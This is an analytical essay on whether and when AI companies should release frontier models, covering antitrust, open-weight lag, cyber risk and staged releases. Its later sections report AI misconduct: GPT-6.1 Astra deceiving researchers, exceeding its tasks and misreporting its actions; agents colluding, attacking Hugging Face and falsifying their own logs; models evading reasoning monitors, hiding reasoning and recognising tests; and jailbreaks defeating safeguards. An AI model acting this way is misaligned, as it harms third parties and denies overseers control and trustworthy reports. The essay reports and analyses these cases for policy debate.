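Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, hoping to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that the leaders agreed to slow progress below the speed that competition would produce, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They accept that each company may decide to slow down on its own. They also do not object to companies asking the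 government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that behave alike without agreeing to do so don't break this rule, so the legal risk depends largely on whether an essay and some approving replies amount to an agreement. If they do, good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that defendants cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition is itself harmful, which is close to the companies' reason for wanting to slow down.

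The plaintiffs' case has a weakness on safety. They argue that competition makes each company responsible for its own conduct, but the companies use that competition as an excuse for not delaying releases. If the companies may not agree among themselves, the government has to set the pace or let them set it together.

### The argument about China

An agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead, and that Chinese developers are closing the gap with open-weight models. Willison (2026) recounts Amodei's warning that authoritarian states might end up with stronger models than American companies have.

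Competition is a serious reason to keep developing models, but a weaker reason to release them. A company can train a stronger model, use it in its own research and offer it to the government before releasing it to the public. But income from customers pays for later models, so a long delay would eventually slow development.

Early release can even help competitors catch up. They can send a model large numbers of questions and train their own on its answers, a practice called distillation. They can't do this while the model is private. Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

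The pace of American AI development may also affect what China does. Patell and Guest point out that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up with the United States. If so, the argument about China has the same flaw as the argument about competing companies, because each side treats the other's pace as fixed when it partly depends on their own.

### When an agreement removes the excuse

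A company cannot say that a rival would have released anyway if the rival had made a binding agreement to wait. To remove that excuse, the agreement must cover everyone who could release a similar model soon, and outsiders must be able to tell whether anyone is breaking it. An agreement among four American companies would remove the excuse for a model that only those four could match within a year, but would weaken it less for a model that a Chinese company could match in a month.

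How strict an agreement must be depends on what the companies want. *Axios* compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone wait. Each company then has a reason to break a promise to wait, so someone must be able to punish cheating. But if each company would rather wait as long as the others do, which game theorists call an assurance game, it needs only good evidence that the others are waiting. Ball's point about profits suggests that companies would be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would probably need penalties.

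Public statements of willingness to slow down already weaken the excuse that a competitor would have released anyway. After 12 September, none of the four leaders could easily claim that the others would refuse to slow down under any circumstances, only that nobody had yet arranged a lawful way to do it. Amodei had called for slower development, not a halt to releases, so Anthropic did not contradict him when it released Claude Fable 5.2 two months later. But the company's case for going ahead now depends partly on how hard it has tried to get a common rule.

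Even the plaintiffs accept that a company may ask the government to regulate everyone, so it can try to make its rivals wait without breaking antitrust law. If it instead lobbies against a rule that would require a delay, it has little right to complain that its rivals won't wait.

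## What cannot be undone after a model is released?

A company can switch off a model that it hosts, but once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can collect every copy. The company also cannot make competitors forget how it built the model, or that such a model is possible. It can withdraw a product that people rely on, but they may resist, and OpenAI once gave in within a day. People who call a release irreversible often don't say which of these they mean, though this affects whether waiting would help.

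### Weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone on 4chan, an anonymous online forum, posted a link to the weights. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* mentions Reddit comments that Meta had approved applicants without asking many questions. Meta got some websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them directly with each other.

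According to The Decoder, the hardware needed for the largest versions was still a significant barrier. But a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. For less than $600, a team at Stanford University trained the same version to follow instructions. The team soon took its public demonstration offline because of the cost and weak content filters, but left the training data and code online for anyone to use.

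Solaiman had warned a month before the leak that a company cannot reliably restrict a download to approved people, because researchers share files within their own circles. The Decoder concluded more broadly that anyone who believes responsible deployment has already failed "may have a good case". The leak is weak evidence for that conclusion, because OpenAI had by then hosted GPT-3 for nearly three years without the weights becoming public, while Meta had sent copies of its model to people it could not supervise.

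### Methods, and proof that something works

A company can keep a model's weights secret and still help others build a similar one. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the larger versions. That June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had recreated the largest version and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he wanted developers to get used to being cautious before more dangerous models arrived. His version turned out to be much weaker than the original. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, the group that argued for giving researchers open weights.

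In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, trained and published their own copy of the largest version of GPT-2. They used roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing and considered the copy about as good as OpenAI's original. OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights had therefore kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months. OpenAI released the original in November. Copying a leading model today would be too expensive for students but not for a large company.

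Competitors can also learn from a model whose method is secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. It hid most of this reasoning from users and published little about the training. A hundred and thirty days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned in a similar way, and published its weights and a paper explaining how it was trained. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, so nobody can tell how much OpenAI's success helped. But a company that knows an approach works can spend heavily on it with less fear of wasting the money.

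A company that withholds a model protects the public from its misuse, but if the company publishes impressive test scores, it still shows competitors what to aim for.

### Reliance on a product

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, and others wrote that they had lost a friend. The next day Sam Altman said paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. In January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice, and on 13 February it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite new protests and petitions. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though this could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

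Withdrawing GPT-4o was technically easy both times. In April 2025, OpenAI had also reversed, within days, an update that made the same model flatter users. A company will find it harder to remove something that many customers love and that harms a few than to correct a fault that annoys them. Taking a chatbot away suddenly may also hurt the people who depend on it most, which is a good reason to study dependence before millions of people develop it.

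People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't face this problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this permanence as a benefit of open-weight models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Even if a company never publishes its model's weights, other developers usually publish the weights of a similarly capable model some months later. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. He took an open-weight model's score and looked for the date when a publicly available closed model (one whose weights are secret) first reached it.

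The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. This lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. For other well-known models, the lag on release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

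Raschka points out that companies may have had private models with these scores earlier. His figures may therefore understate the time between a company first building a model with some ability and anyone being able to download a model with the same ability.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used the Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. The best closed models had matched the score of the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026.

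AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated company networks. One network had about 20 machines and took 32 steps to break through, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it, and about as well on the network as closed models released nearly seven months before it. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results allow comparisons between models but don't measure how well they would do against a company watching for attacks.

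| Who measured it | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The leading models since January | Four months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Four to seven months |

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 tests, found a lag of about 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can see the questions in a public test and may train on them, deliberately or not. Three months is therefore probably a low estimate of the general lag.

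### What defenders can do with the time

A six-month lag helps defenders only if they can use the closed model while attackers have nothing as good. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to everyone about five months later. It also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

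Finding a software flaw protects users only once the maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Until then, a public fix can help attackers. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that were public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached the browser's users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A browser maker can send out updates faster, but a hospital with old equipment would find it harder to update quickly, and six months may not be enough time.

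When the lag ends, the ability also becomes cheaper to use. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated that GLM-5.2 would cost $6.12 per task, on tasks that both models always solved.

The lag depends partly on what the leading companies do. A company that gives a model only to a few trusted defenders also keeps competitors from distilling it, so it may gain more time than these figures suggest, although we can't tell from them how much more.

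### Two conclusions from the same fact

Critics of early release conclude that a company should wait, since it can release a model later but can't take one back. Defenders conclude that the ability will spread whatever one company does, so people should start adapting while the models are still fairly weak.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, made a version of the defenders' case in early October 2026, arguing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He thought the leak would have led to more attacks, speeding up an existing problem rather than creating a new kind of danger. As evidence, he cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached Mythos's level more than a month earlier without causing much visible change.

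Weeks of reported hacks and newly disclosed flaws followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

Even before October, his evidence was weaker than it looked. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months. If GLM-5.3 did little harm in its first month, that may be partly because Anthropic had kept the weights of Mythos secret and given defenders a head start.

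The critics' argument is strongest for weights, because a company can keep them secret for years. It is weaker for methods and for the knowledge that something is possible, because competitors may discover these for themselves. The defenders are right that abilities spread, but waiting another six months could still be worthwhile. They also want society to adapt early, but this is mainly a reason to offer hosted access, because people can get used to a chatbot, and schools and governments can respond to it, without anyone being able to download the model.

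### The value of waiting

Waiting to release a model can be better than releasing it immediately, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 10% chance of causing a harm of 200. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of −11. If a delay reduces the value by 2 but reveals whether the model is harmful, the company can release a good model and cancel a harmful one, so waiting has an expected value of 7. Nobody knows the real numbers for a language model.

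| Situation | Release now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can limit the harm | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Recall limits the harm to 20 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 | 7 |
| A rival causes the same harm anyway | −11 | 7 − 0.1 × 200 = −13 |
| Research detects only half of harmful models | −11 | 7 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 = −3 |

When nobody can limit the harm, waiting is worth 18 more than immediate release, and it is also better than cancelling the model straight away, which is worth 0. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the principle in 1974 with the example of building on wild land. Someone who builds now can't restore the land after learning that it was precious, while waiting leaves both options open. An irreversible decision therefore has the extra disadvantage of removing the chance to use later information.

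If the company can recall the model in time to limit the harm to 20, the two options are equal, and if it can keep the harm below 20, immediate release is better. This is the strongest argument for learning from use, but it applies only to hosted models. The company also has to notice the harm quickly, and a recall doesn't undo some harms, such as the theft of data by a hacker who used the model.

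If a rival will cause the same harm anyway and nobody uses the delay to reduce it, waiting prevents nothing and the company loses 2. But if defenders used the delay to prevent more than a tenth of the harm, waiting would again be better than immediate release. A head start like the one Anthropic gave defenders could plausibly prevent that much harm from some kinds of attack.

If research misses half of the harmful models, waiting for its results and releasing a model only if it passes is still better than releasing at once, but worse than never releasing. The company should plan to release a model that passes only if the research detects more than 65% of harmful ones. Someone who distrusts the available tests therefore has a reason to oppose the release altogether, rather than ask for a short delay.

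### A safeguard in the weights

Any lasting protection for an open-weight model has to be in the weights. Moonshot tried to build some into Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks, but not general programming, from the training data and from the exercises in which the model learned by trial and error. The company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

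To measure how far it had cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of a test in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
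| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also lowered the model's score below that of DeepSeek's model, so on this test Moonshot's release did not improve on the best open-weight hacking tool. But the released model was still far more capable than K3, because the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

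One likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing the program well, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. Another is that K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more of the later training, may have kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

Removing dangerous material before training may work better for subjects that are easier to separate from other material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models then resisted long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, though they could still use it if someone supplied it in the prompt.

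K3.1 Pro matched recent closed models despite Moonshot's cuts. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that, on three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

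## What happened when companies held a model back?

Companies have held back several models since 2019, and these cases are the closest test of the critics' advice. The delays gave software makers time to repair flaws and developers time to build safeguards. But GPT-2 was the only case in which a company used the delay largely for outside research into the model's risks. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't limit the company's own use of it, and the best-known AI accident of 2026 happened during a company's internal tests.

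| Model | Who had access at first | Main reason | How long | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | Four research institutions | Fear of mass-produced false news | Nearly nine months in 2019 | Outsiders studied persuasion, extremism, prejudice and detection |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Nine weeks, until a version with stronger safeguards | Partners looked for flaws in their own software |
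| GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | A request from the US government | A few weeks planned | OpenAI continued testing |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI and its outside testers | Hacking ability, and the break-in at Hugging Face | Several weeks | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and its own security |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No customers | It exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions | Cancelled | OpenAI prepared GPT-6.2 |
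| Gemini 4 Argon | A limited group | Safety concerns | No end date given on 30 September 2026 | At least one outside firm tested it |

### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. The smallest, with 124 million weights, came out with the announcement in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August. The full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out in November.

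Academics complained from the start that they could not check whether the model was dangerous. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University told The Verge that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving the danger. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. The complaint was fair in February, because OpenAI had published samples of the full model's writing, but outsiders could not find out how often it wrote that well or whether its false articles would fool anyone.

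The complaint was weaker by August, when OpenAI was working with four American research institutions that could study the full model. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases. The University of Texas studied whether software could still recognise the model's text after someone had trained the model further.

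OpenAI reported some of the results in November. On a ten-point scale of credibility, Cornell's readers gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each version was about twice the size of the one before, but the second doubling raised the score much less than the first. Staged release let OpenAI learn this before it released the full model.

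Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists, and it could then produce propaganda for each group. OpenAI released the full model anyway, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two recent graduates had published a copy of similar quality, so a longer delay would have achieved little.

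Other developers had also been cautious. By late August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size model. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator, about the size of the GPT-2 versions already public. The two graduates published their copy within days of OpenAI's report on these talks. Still, several groups had held back for months without a binding agreement, which is some evidence against the claim that a competitor will always release at once. They had less to lose by waiting than companies do now, because nobody was making much money from such models then.

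### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. A data leak had already revealed the model's existence in March, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations use the model to find flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic (2026) named eleven outside partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers* that the restriction seemed necessary, and noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

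In June the scheme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to everyone. Approved organisations got the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access to the model's hacking abilities, and security teams can apply for them.

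Less than three months before this release, Anthropic had considered the model too dangerous to release because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic may have changed its mind because it had built better safeguards. It also had a business reason to hurry, since it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before.

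OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2, while most of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used the company's model to make their own software safer. That work probably prevented some break-ins, but it could not show how ordinary people would use Fable 5, or how much damage they could do if they got around its safeguards.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 widely, but on 26 June 2026 it opened the model only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) that it had told the government who these partners were. According to The Information, Sam Altman described a more active role for the government in a memo to staff, writing that it would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

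OpenAI said it would keep testing during the preview. It had already run an automated search for jailbreaks that worked on many kinds of request, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 chip.

OpenAI also thought that waiting would deny defenders a useful tool. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing flaws than at using them in real attacks. The company warned that this opportunity to help defenders might shrink as models got better at attacking.

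One test OpenAI ran before the preview came close to studying public use without a public release. The company took people's ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, rewrite the last reply in each. Software then counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. The results suggested that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, while forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2.

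This test, like the coding tasks that OpenAI replayed for Astra, depends on records from an earlier product. It also does not show how the person would have responded to the new reply, so it can detect bad advice but not a habit or dependence that develops over weeks.

### The pause before GPT-6 Astra

During its two-week pause in training in August, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. It also delayed Astra's release while it tested new safeguards. It kept one large training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra six days later.

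OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. On a set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their systems.

OpenAI also built a test based on the break-in. It gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking exercises and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

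In the UK AI Security Institute's own simulation, Astra did sometimes pursue targets outside the exercise, which is a reason not to rely too much on that zero. A model can pass a test based on the last accident and still fail in a slightly different situation. This is a good argument for letting outsiders design some of the tests during a delay.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that such pauses will mean much, because GPT-6.1 already existed and OpenAI could apparently do most of its training within a week. The objection is convincing if a pause is meant to slow AI down. But OpenAI paused mainly to secure its systems and improve its safeguards, and two weeks can be enough to do some of that.

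### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company expected the model to be much better at completing tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series, got its own safety report about a month after the cancellation.

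Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two kinds of test. One measured whether the model did only what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false report may not notice that the model did something unauthorised.

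OpenAI's decision was popular with the scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people debated it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Baronchelli added that the public information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

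Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the cancellation "great news" but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called it a small step and asked for enforceable, government-led rules. Newman-Griffis did not see slowing AI down as the goal, while Baronchelli wanted companies to slow deployment and continue the research.

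Barez also warned that OpenAI might train a model to do better on the tests that exposed the problem without removing its cause. The next version of Astra could show whether that happened.

On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main points. On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model released in September, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

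OpenAI increased monitoring, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach the "High" level for speeding up AI research. It also adjusted when the model refuses dangerous requests, after finding that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse.

These main points compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so they do not show how far OpenAI had corrected the faults of GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.1 often acted without permission and GPT-6.2 rarely does, cancelling GPT-6.1 protected users from a much worse model. But inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons for the cancellation, and in one respect GPT-6.2 still reported less accurately than GPT-6, which was already on sale. Mowshowitz argues that even equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become less reliable as models get better at recognising them.

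OpenAI cancelled one GPT-6.1 model that had failed, but went ahead with another, GPT-6.1 Terra. On 26 October it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for Terra, which includes tests of whether the model respects restrictions and avoids deceiving users.

Google made a less drastic choice on 30 September, when it said it would release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited group for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published a measure of how often Argon guesses when it doesn't have the answer to a factual question. So outsiders can evaluate a model before everyone has it, though this test had little to do with the most serious dangers.

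### The break-in at Hugging Face

Withholding a model offers little protection if the danger comes from the developer's own tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, running them as agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards and made the models less likely to refuse so that it could find the limits of their ability.

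According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents working on them looked for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

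The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their answers. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but believed that a second check would catch them. METR understands that no such check existed. The agents also recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but joined it anyway. In about 7% of the records METR examined, agents had falsified small parts of the account of their own actions.

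OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. It had already started to contain the damage when OpenAI's teams got in touch, although OpenAI (2026) says its security staff had also noticed unusual activity.

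METR's account covers only part of the incident. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate and could remove almost any non-public information from the report. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was outside the scope of the investigation. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

A delay in release would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol took part about two weeks after its limited preview began, alongside a stronger research prototype that OpenAI says was "never intended for public release". No rule about releases would have applied to that prototype. OpenAI also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI's testers were using a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with weaker safeguards than the version its customers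 had.

Critics who want more testing before release therefore have to consider how companies run the tests. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and California has since sued the company over the incident. By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had introduced an alignment test that models must pass before its staff can use them. Internal use therefore now requires a release decision too, though OpenAI still decides whether a model has passed.

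Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Few of these incidents would become public unless the companies disclosed them.

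### Should the strongest models stay inside?

By November some people at the leading companies doubted they could ever release their strongest models safely. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and, in some internal tests, difficult or impossible to control. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

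Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option was to use the strongest models only inside the company. Anonymous accounts cannot show how many employees held each view, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the employees who spoke know more about the unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies.

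Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic is right about the limits of secrecy, but its remark is not an argument for releasing the model. When a company uses a model only internally, criminals cannot use it unless they steal it, and customers cannot become dependent on it. But the model could still escape its test environment or sabotage the company's research. A company worried about both kinds of harm has to restrict its own use as well, or postpone training until it has better controls.

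The public can get some of a model's benefits without access to it. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and other mathematicians can read and check the proof without the model. Companies could also share results in medicine or materials science, or offer narrow products built with a strong model. This would be a poor substitute for anyone who needs the model itself, such as a programmer whose competitors have access to it.

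### Publicity, unequal access and power

A company can gain a lot of attention by saying that its model is too dangerous to release. Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2, and the same suspicion is reasonable when a company is about to sell shares. By restricting Mythos, Anthropic made the model sound powerful to investors and customers long before most of them could try it.

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that companies held models back mainly for publicity. The news about Mythos first came from a leak, and the partners' results confirmed that it was good at finding flaws. Anthropic had also held back the first Claude in 2022, when few people knew of it. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the attention it got was mostly for having built a model that deceived its testers. A company can have mixed motives and still be right about the danger, so it matters more whether outsiders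 can check its claim. They could do this for GPT-2 by August 2019, and to a large extent for Mythos, but the public has much less evidence about GPT-6.1.

Unequal access is a stronger criticism. All eleven of Anthropic's first outside partners had their headquarters in the United States, and most were very large companies. Anthropic had a good reason to start with them, because a repair to Windows or Linux also protects users outside Project Glasswing. But a small software maker left out had to wait for a public version that refuses much of the same work. Even with 200 partners, Anthropic was choosing which organisations could defend themselves with the best available tool.

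During the preview of GPT-5.6, the US government had some of the power to decide who got access. A government may know more than a company about which customers are a security risk, but it could also favour domestic companies or political allies. Outsiders would struggle to detect this if the customer list stayed private. Publishing clear criteria for access would reduce the problem without giving the model to everyone.

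After the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI. Delangue has a commercial reason to hold this view, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models. But his company also used open models to deal with the attack, and no AI developer could withdraw them.

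Withholding models could concentrate power further as AI develops faster. If a company keeps every model to itself for six months before releasing it, the public is always six months behind. If the company starts improving its models twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the public will be about twice as far behind in ability with the same six-month delay. The company can meanwhile use its private models to build the next ones. Stopping only the releases would leave the company with that advantage, but stopping training too would limit it.

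## By what ethical standards can a release decision be judged?

People judge release decisions by at least five ethical standards, which lead to different conclusions about GPT-4. OpenAI could have defended the March 2023 launch by weighing expected benefits against harms, or by counting only the risk that GPT-4 added. Under a precautionary standard, it would have waited until the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had tested the final version. OpenAI also did not meet the other two standards, because the public had not approved what was partly an experiment, and the company had not published an argument that the remaining risk was acceptable.

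| Standard | Rule | Main weakness | Verdict on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit against harm | Release if the likely benefits outweigh the likely harms | Needs probabilities that nobody has | Probably release |
| Marginal risk | Count only the harm the model adds to what people can already do | Each release raises the baseline for the next | Release |
| Precaution | Do not use uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring serious dangers | Precautions carry risks too | Wait for the missing tests |
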